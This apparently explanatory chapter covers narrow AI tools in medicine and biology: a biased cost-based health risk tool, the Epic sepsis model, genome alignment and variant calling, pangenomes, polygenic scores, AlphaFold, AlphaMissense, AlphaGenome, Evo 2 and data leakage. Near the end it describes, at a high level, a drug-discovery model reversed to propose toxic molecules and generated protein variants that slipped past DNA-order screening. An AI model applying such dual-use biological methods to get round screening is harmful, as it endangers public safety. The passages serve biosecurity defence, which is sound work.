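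The researchers had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the tool automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

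The tool was good at predicting costs. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, demands from jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Although the tool did not use race as an input, its accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' needs.

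The gap between cost and need ran in one direction for one group of people, unlike the luck in the job test, which affects all groups alike and can be reduced by averaging more tests. More data or a better algorithm would only have predicted the wrong quantity, cost, more accurately.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side of it were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new models on the hospital's records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The highest-risk group under the chronic-conditions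 model accounted for only a little less of the total cost, at 12.1% compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

The tool also had human reviewers, as advocates of narrow AI recommend, but they corrected very little. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave doctors background information and prompted them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

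Of the five conditions, the tool mainly fails the first, because its objective did not cover the needs of people who have trouble getting care. It easily meets the fourth, since it can only produce a score. As for the second, the industry did check such tools. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used ones, including this one, but judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so the check had the same flaw as the objective. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the tool would have passed a conventional test of validity.

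A better check need not have required much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. But someone had to suspect a problem first, and this one was hard to notice because patients who never heard of the programme had no reason to complain about missing it.

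### A sepsis alarm that did worse outside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

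Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled outside tests with a total cohort of 922,754 and got 0.65.

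One likely reason for the gap is that Epic and the outside researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the University of Michigan's IHPI, one of the study's authors says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based only on billing codes is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Epic, like the developer of the cost tool, measured success by an administrative record.

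In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point to two other possible causes. The model may have generalised poorly from the hospitals where Epic developed it to others, which is a form of extremal failure. It also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a prescription predicts a diagnosis of sepsis, and the model could score well by relying on it. But an alert that follows the prescription would not help anyone, because it tells the doctor what she already suspects.

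In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these problems and that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. The 2026 study evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites, and it remained useful when the study counted only predictions made before doctors had acted. This is good evidence that a developer can repair a narrow tool once outsiders have identified its faults.

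The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. These figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

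The model's alerts can affect even the data used to check it. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small. The definition also misses anyone whose sepsis staff never recognised or treated.

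So the sepsis model satisfies the fourth condition, because it can only raise an alert, and partly satisfies the second and third. It meets the fifth unevenly. A nurse recognises a false alarm at the bedside, but staff may not discover a missed case until the patient deteriorates, when treatment may be too late. Replacing the software is much easier than reversing that harm, but hospitals have been slow to replace it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version.

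## Why does comparing genomes need no human values?

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. Biologists write it as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for four chemical bases. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters. When cells copy DNA, they sometimes swap, drop or insert letters by mistake, and biologists compare strings to find these differences. A mouse gene that closely resembles a human one probably descends from the same ancestral gene and may do the same job. A single-letter difference from the usual version of a gene may explain a patient's illness.

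The letter at a given place in a patient's DNA does not depend on what she, her doctor or the programmer wants, so a program can find it without any information about people's wishes. People still have to choose a scoring rule, a genome to compare hers with and a use for the result. Their interests matter very little in choosing the scoring rule and a great deal in deciding how to use the result.

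### Finding the best match

Sequence alignment places two strings one above the other and leaves a gap where one string has a letter the other lacks. In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a method that always finds the highest-scoring arrangement. Suppose a biologist compares ACGT with AGT, and she scores a match as +1, a mismatch as −1 and a gap as −1.

The program fills in a table. The entry *F(i, j)* is the best score for the first *i* letters of AGT against the first *j* letters of ACGT. Pairing letters with nothing but gaps costs 1 each, so *F(i, 0) = −i* and *F(0, j) = −j*. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers:

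- *F(i−1, j−1) + s*, which pairs the two current letters, where *s* is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't;
- *F(i−1, j) − 1*, which pairs the current letter of AGT with a gap;
- *F(i, j−1) − 1*, which pairs the current letter of ACGT with a gap.

| | – | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| **A** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **G** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **T** | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

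Pairing A with A gives 0 + 1 = 1. The C has no partner, so the program moves one cell to the right and subtracts 1, which gives 0. Pairing G with G brings the score back to 1, and pairing T with T raises it to 2, the number in the bottom right corner. Tracing those steps backwards gives the arrangement:

```
A C G T
A - G T
```

Each entry in the table depends only on neighbouring entries that already hold the best possible scores, so no other arrangement can beat a score of 2. Anyone can check this by redoing the table by hand.

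### BLAST and chance matches

The table needs one entry for every pair of letters. Comparing a gene of 1,000 letters with a whole human genome takes about 3 trillion entries, and biologists often want to search far more DNA than that. *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search* describes how BLAST, a program published in 1990, saves time by skipping most of the table.

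BLAST also works on proteins, which are strings of 20 kinds of amino acid. It first cuts the query into short words. *Residue Adjacency Matrix Based Feature Engineering for Predicting Cysteine Reactivity in Proteins* gives the example of PLDAG, which becomes PLD, LDA and DAG. BLAST then lists the words that would score well against these, scans the database for exact copies of them, and extends each hit in both directions until the score starts to fall. If a related protein contains none of the listed words, BLAST never examines it, so it can miss the best match.

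BLAST gives each match it does find an E-value. *A BLAST from the past* defines this as the number of matches with at least that score that one would expect if the query and the database were random strings. The basic formula is *E = K m n e^(−λS)*, where *m* is the length of the query, *n* is the length of the database and *S* is the score. *K* and *λ* are constants that depend on the scoring rule. (The program also shortens *m* and *n* slightly to allow for the ends of sequences, as *iBLAST* explains.)

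For one protein scoring table, *Optimal neighborhood indexing for protein similarity search* gives *K* = 0.139 and *λ* = 0.320. Suppose a biologist uses a 300-letter protein to search a database of 100 million letters. A match that scores 60 has an *E* of about 19, so she could expect about 19 matches that good from random strings alone and should ignore it. A match that scores 100 has an *E* of about 0.00005, or about one chance match in every 19,000 searches. If the database doubles in size, *E* doubles too, and the same match becomes slightly weaker evidence.

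A low E-value is evidence only that the similarity between two sequences isn't due to chance. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* describes the chance explanation as the hypothesis that the similarity is an artefact of matching two random sequences as well as possible. A low E-value doesn't show what the protein does, so the biologist still has to find that out in the laboratory.

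### DeepVariant

Needleman, Wunsch and the programmers of BLAST wrote their rules down. DeepVariant, which Google released in 2017, uses deep learning instead.

Sequencing machines produce a genome in fragments called reads. A common kind of machine produces about a billion reads, each about 100 letters long, as DePristo and Poplin (2017) explain in *DeepVariant*. On average, about 33 reads cover each position, and between 0.1% and 10% of the letters are wrong. Software finds where each read fits on a reference genome, a standard human sequence that laboratories share. Where a read differs from the reference, either the person has a genetic variant or the machine made a mistake.

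Many cases are easy. If 16 of 33 reads show G where the reference has A, the person probably inherited a G from one parent, but if only one read does, the G is probably an error. Cases are difficult when the count falls in between, or in repetitive stretches where a read fits equally well in several places.

DeepVariant turns this into an image-recognition problem. It stacks the reads around a possible variant into a picture, and a neural network sorts the picture into one of three classes: no variant, a variant on one of the person's two chromosome copies, or a variant on both. DePristo and Poplin's team trained it on tens of millions of examples from genomes whose sequences scientists already knew with high confidence, without building in any special knowledge of genetics. Within a year, DeepVariant won an accuracy award in a public contest whose organisers kept the test genome's answers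 secret.

Nobody can verify the trained network line by line, so DeepVariant's users depend on the checker.

### How good are the answer keys?

The Genome in a Bottle Consortium supplies most of the answer keys, which geneticists call truth sets. It studies the DNA of a few people with many methods and publishes the variants it is confident about. Software then compares a program's calls with the truth set and counts the correct calls, false calls and misses. A laboratory that runs this check, as in *Ensilication preserves high-molecular weight native DNA for clinical long-read sequencing*, counts only results in the regions where the consortium is confident.

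Precision is the share of a program's calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true variants that it finds. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect program gets 1. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best programs now approach 0.999 on the latest truth sets. Each person carries millions of variants, so even that score leaves thousands of errors per person.

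The score also leaves out the hardest parts of the genome. Version 4.2.1, a recent truth set for the most widely used test genome, HG002, excluded the sex chromosomes and 12% of the rest. The consortium had built it largely by fitting reads to a reference genome, which is also how the tested programs work. Where that step fails, the truth set had no entries, so errors there did not lower the programs' scores.

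Hansen and colleagues therefore reconstructed both copies of the man's genome from end to end, and they found no errors in 99.4% of it. Outside the long stretches that occur more than once in the genome, their reconstruction differed from the old truth set in 219 places. Nearly all of these differences were mistakes in the old truth set.

*Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* (Asri, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepVariant against a truth set derived from this reconstruction. With ordinary short reads from one company's machine, standard DeepVariant had a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 97.91%, and made 125,309 errors. The best combination, a newer version of DeepVariant with reads from another company's machine, had a precision of 99.65% and a recall of 99.1%, and made 56,347 errors. Asri and colleagues had trained the newer version on parts of HG002, which could have inflated its scores,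 so they also tested it on a chromosome and a person they had left out of training. It still made fewer errors than the standard version.

Hansen and colleagues tested how much of a person's genome they could rebuild from a list of variants. They inserted DeepVariant's calls from accurate long reads into a reference genome. Depending on the reference and how confident a call had to be, the result covered 93% to 98% of HG002's genome, with one error in roughly every 3,000 to 10,000 letters. Another group's 2024 genome, assembled directly from reads without a reference, covered 99.94%, with about one error in every 126,000 letters.

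Hansen and colleagues also found that a quality checker underestimated the error rates of three genomes by factors of about 6 to 15. The checker compared finished genomes with short strings from raw reads, and the same company's machines had produced some of the genomes and some of the reads. The researchers attribute the underestimates partly to confirmation bias towards that company's data.

### Why these tools pass

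Despite these flaws, genome comparison comes close to meeting all five conditions for trusting an objective. Developers fix the scoring rule, or the trained network, before a patient's sample arrives. The patient's DNA, unlike the records used to check the sepsis alarm, stays the same whatever the software reports, so past accuracy is a fair guide to future accuracy. A variant caller outputs a table of positions and letters, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Another laboratory can check the result by running the same reads through the same open-source program, or by sequencing a fresh sample on a different machine.

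So these tools are easily safe in the weak sense. (Models that generate new sequences raise other questions, because somebody may build what they propose.) Whether they are safe in the strong sense depends mostly on errors. A second laboratory may catch a false call by repeating the test, but a doctor has little reason to look for a variant the program missed. *Variant calling in genomics*, a comparison of several programs, found DeepVariant the most precise but warns that such a comparison is not a clinical validation study. A diagnostic laboratory has to validate the program separately and meet accredited standards. This is ordinary quality control, and it would still be necessary if the program had better values.

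### The scoring rule is a guess about evolution

Needleman and Wunsch's method finds the best score under whatever rule the biologist picks, and different rules can give different answers. Take ACGT and CGTA. If a gap costs 1, the best arrangement shifts one string sideways to line up the shared CGT:

```
A C G T -
- C G T A
```

This has three matches and two gaps, for a score of +1. If the penalty for each gap is 4, the same arrangement scores −5, and leaving the strings unshifted is better because four mismatches score −4. The best alignment under the first penalty suggests that one string lost an A at the front and gained one at the end, while the best under the second suggests that all four letters changed.

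The penalty for a gap reflects an assumption about how often DNA gains or loses letters compared with how often letters change. Many programs give a large penalty for opening a gap and a small one for extending it, because one large deletion is more likely than several small ones in a row. People choose these penalties, but biologists can test them against sequences whose history they know. A poor choice is a mistake about evolution rather than a failure to consider what patients want.

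### Whose genome is the reference?

Choosing a reference genome has more effect on people. If a person's DNA contains a stretch that the reference lacks, reads from that stretch have no correct place to align. The software discards them or puts them in the wrong place, so any variants there are missing from the table. Geneticists call this reference bias. For example, the copy of chromosome 16 that HG002 inherited from his mother contains an extra copy of *DUSP22*, from a gene family associated with several cancers. GRCh38, the usual reference, lacks this extra copy, so every earlier truth set for HG002 left the region out.

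A pangenome reduces the problem by combining many people's genomes into one reference. *A draft human pangenome reference* describes the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's first version, built from the genomes of 47 people. This draft added 119 million letters to GRCh38 and reduced errors in finding small variants by 34%. *Defining and cataloging variants in pangenome graphs* (Salehi Nowbandegani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 29.6 million variants in the draft. For 3.5 million of them, GRCh38 has no sequence to compare against.

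*HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which contains 460 haplotypes, or single sets of chromosomes. Each person has two. Using this version in place of GRCh38 alone cuts small-variant errors by 36% to 52.4%, depending on the sequencing machine. *An Icelandic pangenome reference*, which combines 788 haplotypes, reports disease-causing variants that reference bias had hidden.

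Lucas and colleagues chose most of the new people with an algorithm with its own objective. At each step it picks the person who adds the largest number of common variants (those carried by at least 1% of chromosomes) that the collection still lacks. The consortium's first collection contained 92% of the common small variants in a biobank of about 440,000 Americans, and the second contains 99.4%. For variants with a frequency of 0.1% or more, coverage rose from 62% to 83%.

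But the algorithm could choose only from people earlier projects had sampled, and an American biobank is a poor test of how well the collection represents everyone else. Lucas and colleagues say their estimates leave out populations in Oceania and in East, Central and Southern Africa. Recruiting there also requires trust. Many Indigenous communities rejected the earlier Human Genome Diversity Project because they considered it extractive and disrespectful.

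A larger reference can also introduce errors. In Asri and colleagues' test, the pangenome helped DeepVariant fix 9,272 single-letter errors but caused 5,497 new ones. Some of the new errors appeared because a variant was common in the pangenome but absent from the genome being tested. Asri and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in people with African ancestors, whose populations have kept more genetic diversity, and an average error rate would not show this difference.

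### When a comparison becomes a risk score

Using a person's genome to make a decision about them unavoidably involves people's interests. A polygenic score estimates a person's risk of a disease, or another trait, from many genetic variants. It is a weighted sum, *β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …*, where each *x* is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and each *β* is that variant's estimated effect. The estimates come from genome-wide association studies, which test whether variants are more common in people with the trait.

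*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* reports that fewer than 14% of the participants in those studies have non-European ancestry. It cites earlier work on 17 traits in which scores built from European data were about 37% less accurate for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% less accurate for East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate for African ancestry. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* reports that a later study of 245 traits found a drop of roughly 80% for African ancestry.

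One reason is that the variants in a score are often proxies. A variant may have no effect itself but sit close to one that does, so people usually inherit the two together. If 90% of Europeans with the harmless variant also have the harmful one, but only 50% of people with it elsewhere do, a score that counts the harmless variant will work much better in Europe, even if every laboratory reads that variant correctly.

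Ancestry predicts the accuracy of a polygenic score better for groups than for individuals. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* sorted people into 20 groups by their genetic distance from the participants in the original study. When that study was European, the accuracy of a score for whether people start smoking fell as distance increased, with a correlation of −0.96. But *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that distance only weakly predicts how accurate a score is for a particular person, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well. These findings can both be true because averaging over a large group hides the variation within it.

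Broad labels such as "African" also hide differences between populations. In one African cohort, a score for kidney function built from southern African data explained 0.11% of the variation between people, according to *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function*. A score built from eastern African data explained 0.00028%, which is effectively zero, and neither score would be useful for advising a patient.

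Suppose a hospital offers extra screening to the 5% of patients with the highest scores. Somebody has to choose the disease, the cut-off and how to weigh a missed case against a needless scan. For type 2 diabetes, *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that precision stayed roughly constant as genetic distance increased, while recall rose. That is an improvement for an administrator who mainly wants to find cases, but little change for one who mainly wants to avoid needless scans. The data don't determine which priority is right. If the score ranks patients of African ancestry badly, those who need screening may miss it, much as sicker Black patients missed extra care when a tool ranked them by cost.

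### Privacy

Genomic data can cause harm even when nobody makes a mistake. A person can't change her genome if it is stolen, as she could a password. Her DNA can identify her and reveal that she is likely to develop a disease. Because she shares half of it with each parent and each child, it also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to a test. HG002's donor consented to open publication of his genome, but a patient who gives blood for a diagnosis usually expects her doctor to keep the results private.

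More accurate software makes a leak worse, because an accurate list of variants identifies the person it came from more reliably than one full of errors. A leak can therefore harm that person even if the program worked perfectly. Protection comes from consent, restricted access to the data, and rules about what insurers, employers and the police may do with it.

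## What changes when scientific models predict and design?

A genome-comparison program reports how known sequences differ. Other scientific models predict properties that nobody has measured, such as the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation, and some propose molecules or DNA that have never existed. These models don't act until somebody uses their output, so they remain safe in the weak sense. Safety in the strong sense is harder to establish, because scientists often need predictions where they have no measurements to check them against, and a design can do harm even when the model works perfectly.

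### From comparing proteins to predicting their shape

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape is slow because a laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it and prepare samples, and the attempt can fail at any stage. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* was published, only 35% of human proteins matched an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and many entries covered only a fragment.

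Aligning the sequences of related proteins can help researchers predict the missing shapes. Two amino acids that sit far apart on the chain may touch once the protein has folded. If one has a positive charge and the other a negative one, a mutation in the first weakens the contact, and a matching mutation in the second can restore it. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, and this pattern is visible when thousands of related proteins are lined up. *Starting at Go* describes how researchers turned such correlations into predictions. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, uses deep learning to extract much more information from the same alignments. Its developers used measured structures to train it to predict the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

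CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, provided the check. Entrants predict protein structures without seeing the experimental results. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the 2020 round, report that many of AlphaFold 2's models were almost impossible to tell apart from experimental structures.

*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 scored an average of 0.88 on 96 targets. This score is the average of the shares of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. For a protein with 100 amino acids, a prediction that places 70, 90, 95 and 97 of them within those distances scores 0.88. AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

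### Predicting what a mutation does

A missense mutation swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Some cause disease and most do little, but doctors have classified only a small fraction of the possible ones. AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind built on AlphaFold, scores every possible missense mutation in human proteins by how likely it is to be harmful. According to *AlphaMissenseR*, Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model on "weak labels" from population data. Roughly, mutations are labelled harmless if many people carry them and suspect if nobody seems to.

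*AlphaMissense is better correlated with functional assays of missense impact* (Ljungdahl, Kohani and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaMissense and 38 other predictors with laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many mutations at once. AlphaMissense agreed with the experiments better than earlier programs did. The researchers worked independently of Google DeepMind, and the experiments did not depend on diagnoses.

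Most human genetic variation lies outside the stretches of DNA that encode proteins, but it can still have effects, such as changing how much of a protein a cell makes. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts the results of 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement along it, including gene activity in different tissues. To estimate the effect of a variant, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the variant and compares the predictions.

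*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest outside model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. The margin was sometimes large. With thresholds set so that each model got the direction of an effect right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome identified 41% of a set of variants known to change gene activity, compared with 19% for Borzoi, the previous best model.

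AlphaGenome is the best available model, but it isn't accurate for every purpose. Across 17,675 such variants, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared only the sizes of the effects, the correlation fell to 0.10. So the model is fairly good at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity, but usually poor at predicting by how much. It did much better on the variants with the most extreme predictions. It also underestimates the influence of DNA very far from a gene and still has difficulty predicting differences between cell types.

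### A model that predicts DNA can also write it

Evo 2 has the simpler objective of predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence. Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with NVIDIA and several universities and trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from more than 128,000 genomes.

This objective yields information about disease because natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations. Suppose Evo 2 gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 0.90 and a patient's letter a probability of 0.01. The logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.01/0.90), is −4.5. Such a low score suggests that the change has rarely survived natural selection. In practice, researchers compare the probabilities of longer sequences. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 separated harmless from potentially harmful variants of *BRCA1*, a gene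 linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy.

A program can use the same probabilities to generate DNA by repeatedly picking a next letter and adding it to the sequence. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers used an earlier Evo model in this way, starting from stretches of bacterial DNA. Bacteria often keep genes with related functions close together, so the starting DNA steers the model towards a new gene with a particular function.

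The most ambitious test so far involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. The team trained Evo 2 further on the genomes of related phages and had it design complete new genomes, each with 11 genes. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* reports that 16 of 285 designs reproduced and stopped the target bacteria from growing, without affecting unrelated strains. The researchers also designed DNA to be more accessible to a cell's machinery in one type of human cell than in another. In four of 24 designs, accessibility differed more than twofold between the two cell types.

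Those success rates, about 6% and 17%, are impressive for organisms and switches that had never existed, but a biologist who used an untested design would usually find that it didn't work.

### Data leakage

Developers usually test a model on data they kept out of its training. The test is misleading if information about the answers gets into the training data, or if the test cases are easier than those the model will be used on. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) call these problems data leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, and define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the answer, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship doesn't hold in the real world, so the model does worse there than in the test. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares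 leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types in three groups:

- **The training and test data are not properly separate.** Researchers may have no test set at all, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the whole dataset when they process the data or choose which inputs matter.
- **The model uses an input it should not have.** In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
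- **The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about.** They may come from an earlier period than the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

Proteins are prone to the last problem because they come in families. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 proteins, and 60 of them have close relatives in the training data. The model gets 95% of those right but only 55% of the other 40. Its overall accuracy is 79%, but a laboratory studying a new family should expect 55%. Developers can avoid this problem by putting each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

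Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. One review in genomics found pitfalls in 23 of 41 papers, and two in molecular biology found them in 42 of 59 and 13 of 18. The papers weren't a random sample, so these figures don't give the error rate for science as a whole. A paper with leakage can still have a correct conclusion, but it hasn't shown that the conclusion is correct. The effect of leakage can be large, though, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in prominent studies of civil war prediction, complex models did no better than a decades-old statistical method.

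CASP avoids the most obvious kinds of leakage because entrants don't have the answers. Avsec and colleagues had to separate their training and test data themselves. To test predictions of laboratory measurements, they trained AlphaGenome on three quarters of the genome and used the rest for validation and testing. But the model they used in the 26 variant tests had learned from other models that covered the whole reference genome. It had therefore seen the DNA around the variants, though not necessarily their measured effects, so those results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar stretches of DNA.

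### What a confidence score promises

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around it will match a measured one. A high score doesn't guarantee that the protein keeps the predicted shape when it binds to another molecule, or show whether a drug that fits that shape will help a patient.

Scores for disease can mislead in a different way. AlphaMissense's developers chose a cut-off for "likely pathogenic" that gave 90% precision on ClinVar, a public database of variants that experts have classified, meaning that nine in ten of the ClinVar variants above the cut-off were harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful variants are in the group being tested, so a variant flagged in a different group may not have a 90% chance of being harmful.

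Suppose a program flags 90% of harmful variants and 10% of harmless ones:

| Among 1,000 variants | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 are harmful | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 are harmful | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The program is equally good in both rows. A doctor who sees patients like those in the second row would be wrong about two thirds of the flagged variants if she trusted every flag.

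AlphaMissense can also be less accurate for some genes. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compared its predictions with experiments on 37 variants of *IRF6*, a gene linked to cleft lip and palate. The researchers tested whether each variant could repair a defect in zebrafish that lacked a working copy of the gene. AlphaMissense flagged 34 of the variants as pathogenic, which is largely why it caught every harmful one. But 15 of those 34 repaired the defect, so its precision for this gene was 56%.

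*Making sense of missense* describes a more basic problem with the gene *CPA1*. Variants that give its protein a new, harmful activity are associated with inflammation of the pancreas, but variants that only stop the protein working are typically benign, so damage to the protein is a poor proxy for disease. AlphaMissense often flagged the second kind of variant.

### Who checks when the experiment is slow?

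AlphaGenome scores a variant in less than a second, but testing one in a laboratory may take weeks. Most predictions therefore go untested, and someone has to decide which ones to test.

Drug developers and research biologists usually have a reason to test a model's predictions. A company won't fund a drug trial just because a model ranked a molecule highly. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* paired AlphaGenome's predictions for a blood-group gene with laboratory work. As with variant callers, such tests catch false positives but few misses, because nobody makes a promising molecule if the model ranked it last.

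A doctor has less evidence, because she can't test every variant in zebrafish before an appointment and may need to advise a patient whose variant nobody has studied. The score is safest when used as one piece of evidence alongside family history and other tests. Even then, the evidence can become circular. If laboratories use AlphaMissense to classify variants and then submit those classifications to ClinVar, the program will appear more accurate the next time somebody tests it against ClinVar.

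Designs need stronger checks than predictions do. The variants in a patient's genome occur naturally, but a design program searches for sequences that score well, so it tends to select ones the model has scored too highly, much as hiring the top scorer of 1,000 applicants selects partly for luck. The search may also reach sequences quite unlike any in the training data. An experiment is a much better check on these designs than a second model trained on the same data.

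How well this works depends on how much harm each failure does. The phage team tested about 18 designs for every success. That rate is tolerable when a failure means that some bacteria keep growing in a dish, but it would be unacceptable if the first real test were on a patient.

### A drug-discovery objective in reverse

More accurate models make errors less likely, but they don't prevent misuse and may make it easier. Urbina and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company used software that proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted benefits and penalising predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security implications of new technology, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. The software then proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, none of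 which the researchers made.

The software worked correctly in both runs. It was equally aligned in each, because it searched for molecules that scored well under an objective its users had deliberately chosen.

Value alignment would be poorly suited to this problem, because the software would need to know who was asking and why in order to refuse a harmful request, and a molecule generator has neither piece of information. Somebody could add a filter, but a user with a copy of the code could remove it as easily as these researchers reversed the penalty. General-purpose models that discuss science with their users are different because they can at least be trained to refuse. For a specialised tool, the useful safeguards limit who can use it, what it learns, and what people can make with its output.

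### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms before filling it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examines whether protein design software could defeat this check by altering a harmful protein's sequence enough to avoid a match while keeping its function.

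The heise online article *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised* reports that the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins on a computer and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands got through. Before publishing, the team worked with the companies to update their software. The updated systems caught 97% of the variants the researchers considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news service.

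The repair worked well but not completely, and it covers altered versions of proteins already on a list. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that recognising proteins of concern that nobody has created yet will be a significant challenge. Screening also protects people only if a customer whose order is refused can't go to a company that doesn't check.

### Leaving data out

As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Arc Institute says this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, and that when testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous ones, the results were "effectively random".

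This shows that the choice of data affects what a biological model can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes from the same evidence that outsiders may be unable to judge the abilities of a model trained on private data.

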